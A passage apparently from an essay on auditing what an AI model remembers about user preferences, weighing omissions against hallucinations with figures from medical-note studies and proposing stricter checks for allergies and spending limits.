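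This argument holds only if the user notices the missing preference before it matters. It is persuasive for tastes. If the assistant forgets that Ruth likes window seats, she can easily mention it again. But if it forgets to wait for her confirmation before spending her money, she may not find out until she sees the charge on her bank statement.

The medical studies suggest that a false statement is more likely to be serious than an omission, but that omissions do more harm in total because they are so common. Draper and colleagues found that 18.8 percent of hallucinations were severe, compared with 5.3 percent of omissions, yet omissions made up 60 percent of all severe errors. Asgari and colleagues rated 44 percent of hallucinations (84 errors) and 16.7 percent of omissions (286 errors) as major. These proportions may not apply to an assistant's notes, which should contain far less of the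 conversation than a patient's record.

The audit should therefore set different pass marks for different kinds of preference. For tastes, a system can miss a few but should avoid guessing. For allergies and limits on what the assistant may do, it should record anything that might be a rule, mark it as unconfirmed and ask the user, since Ruth would probably forgive an unnecessary question about whether to book a hotel.
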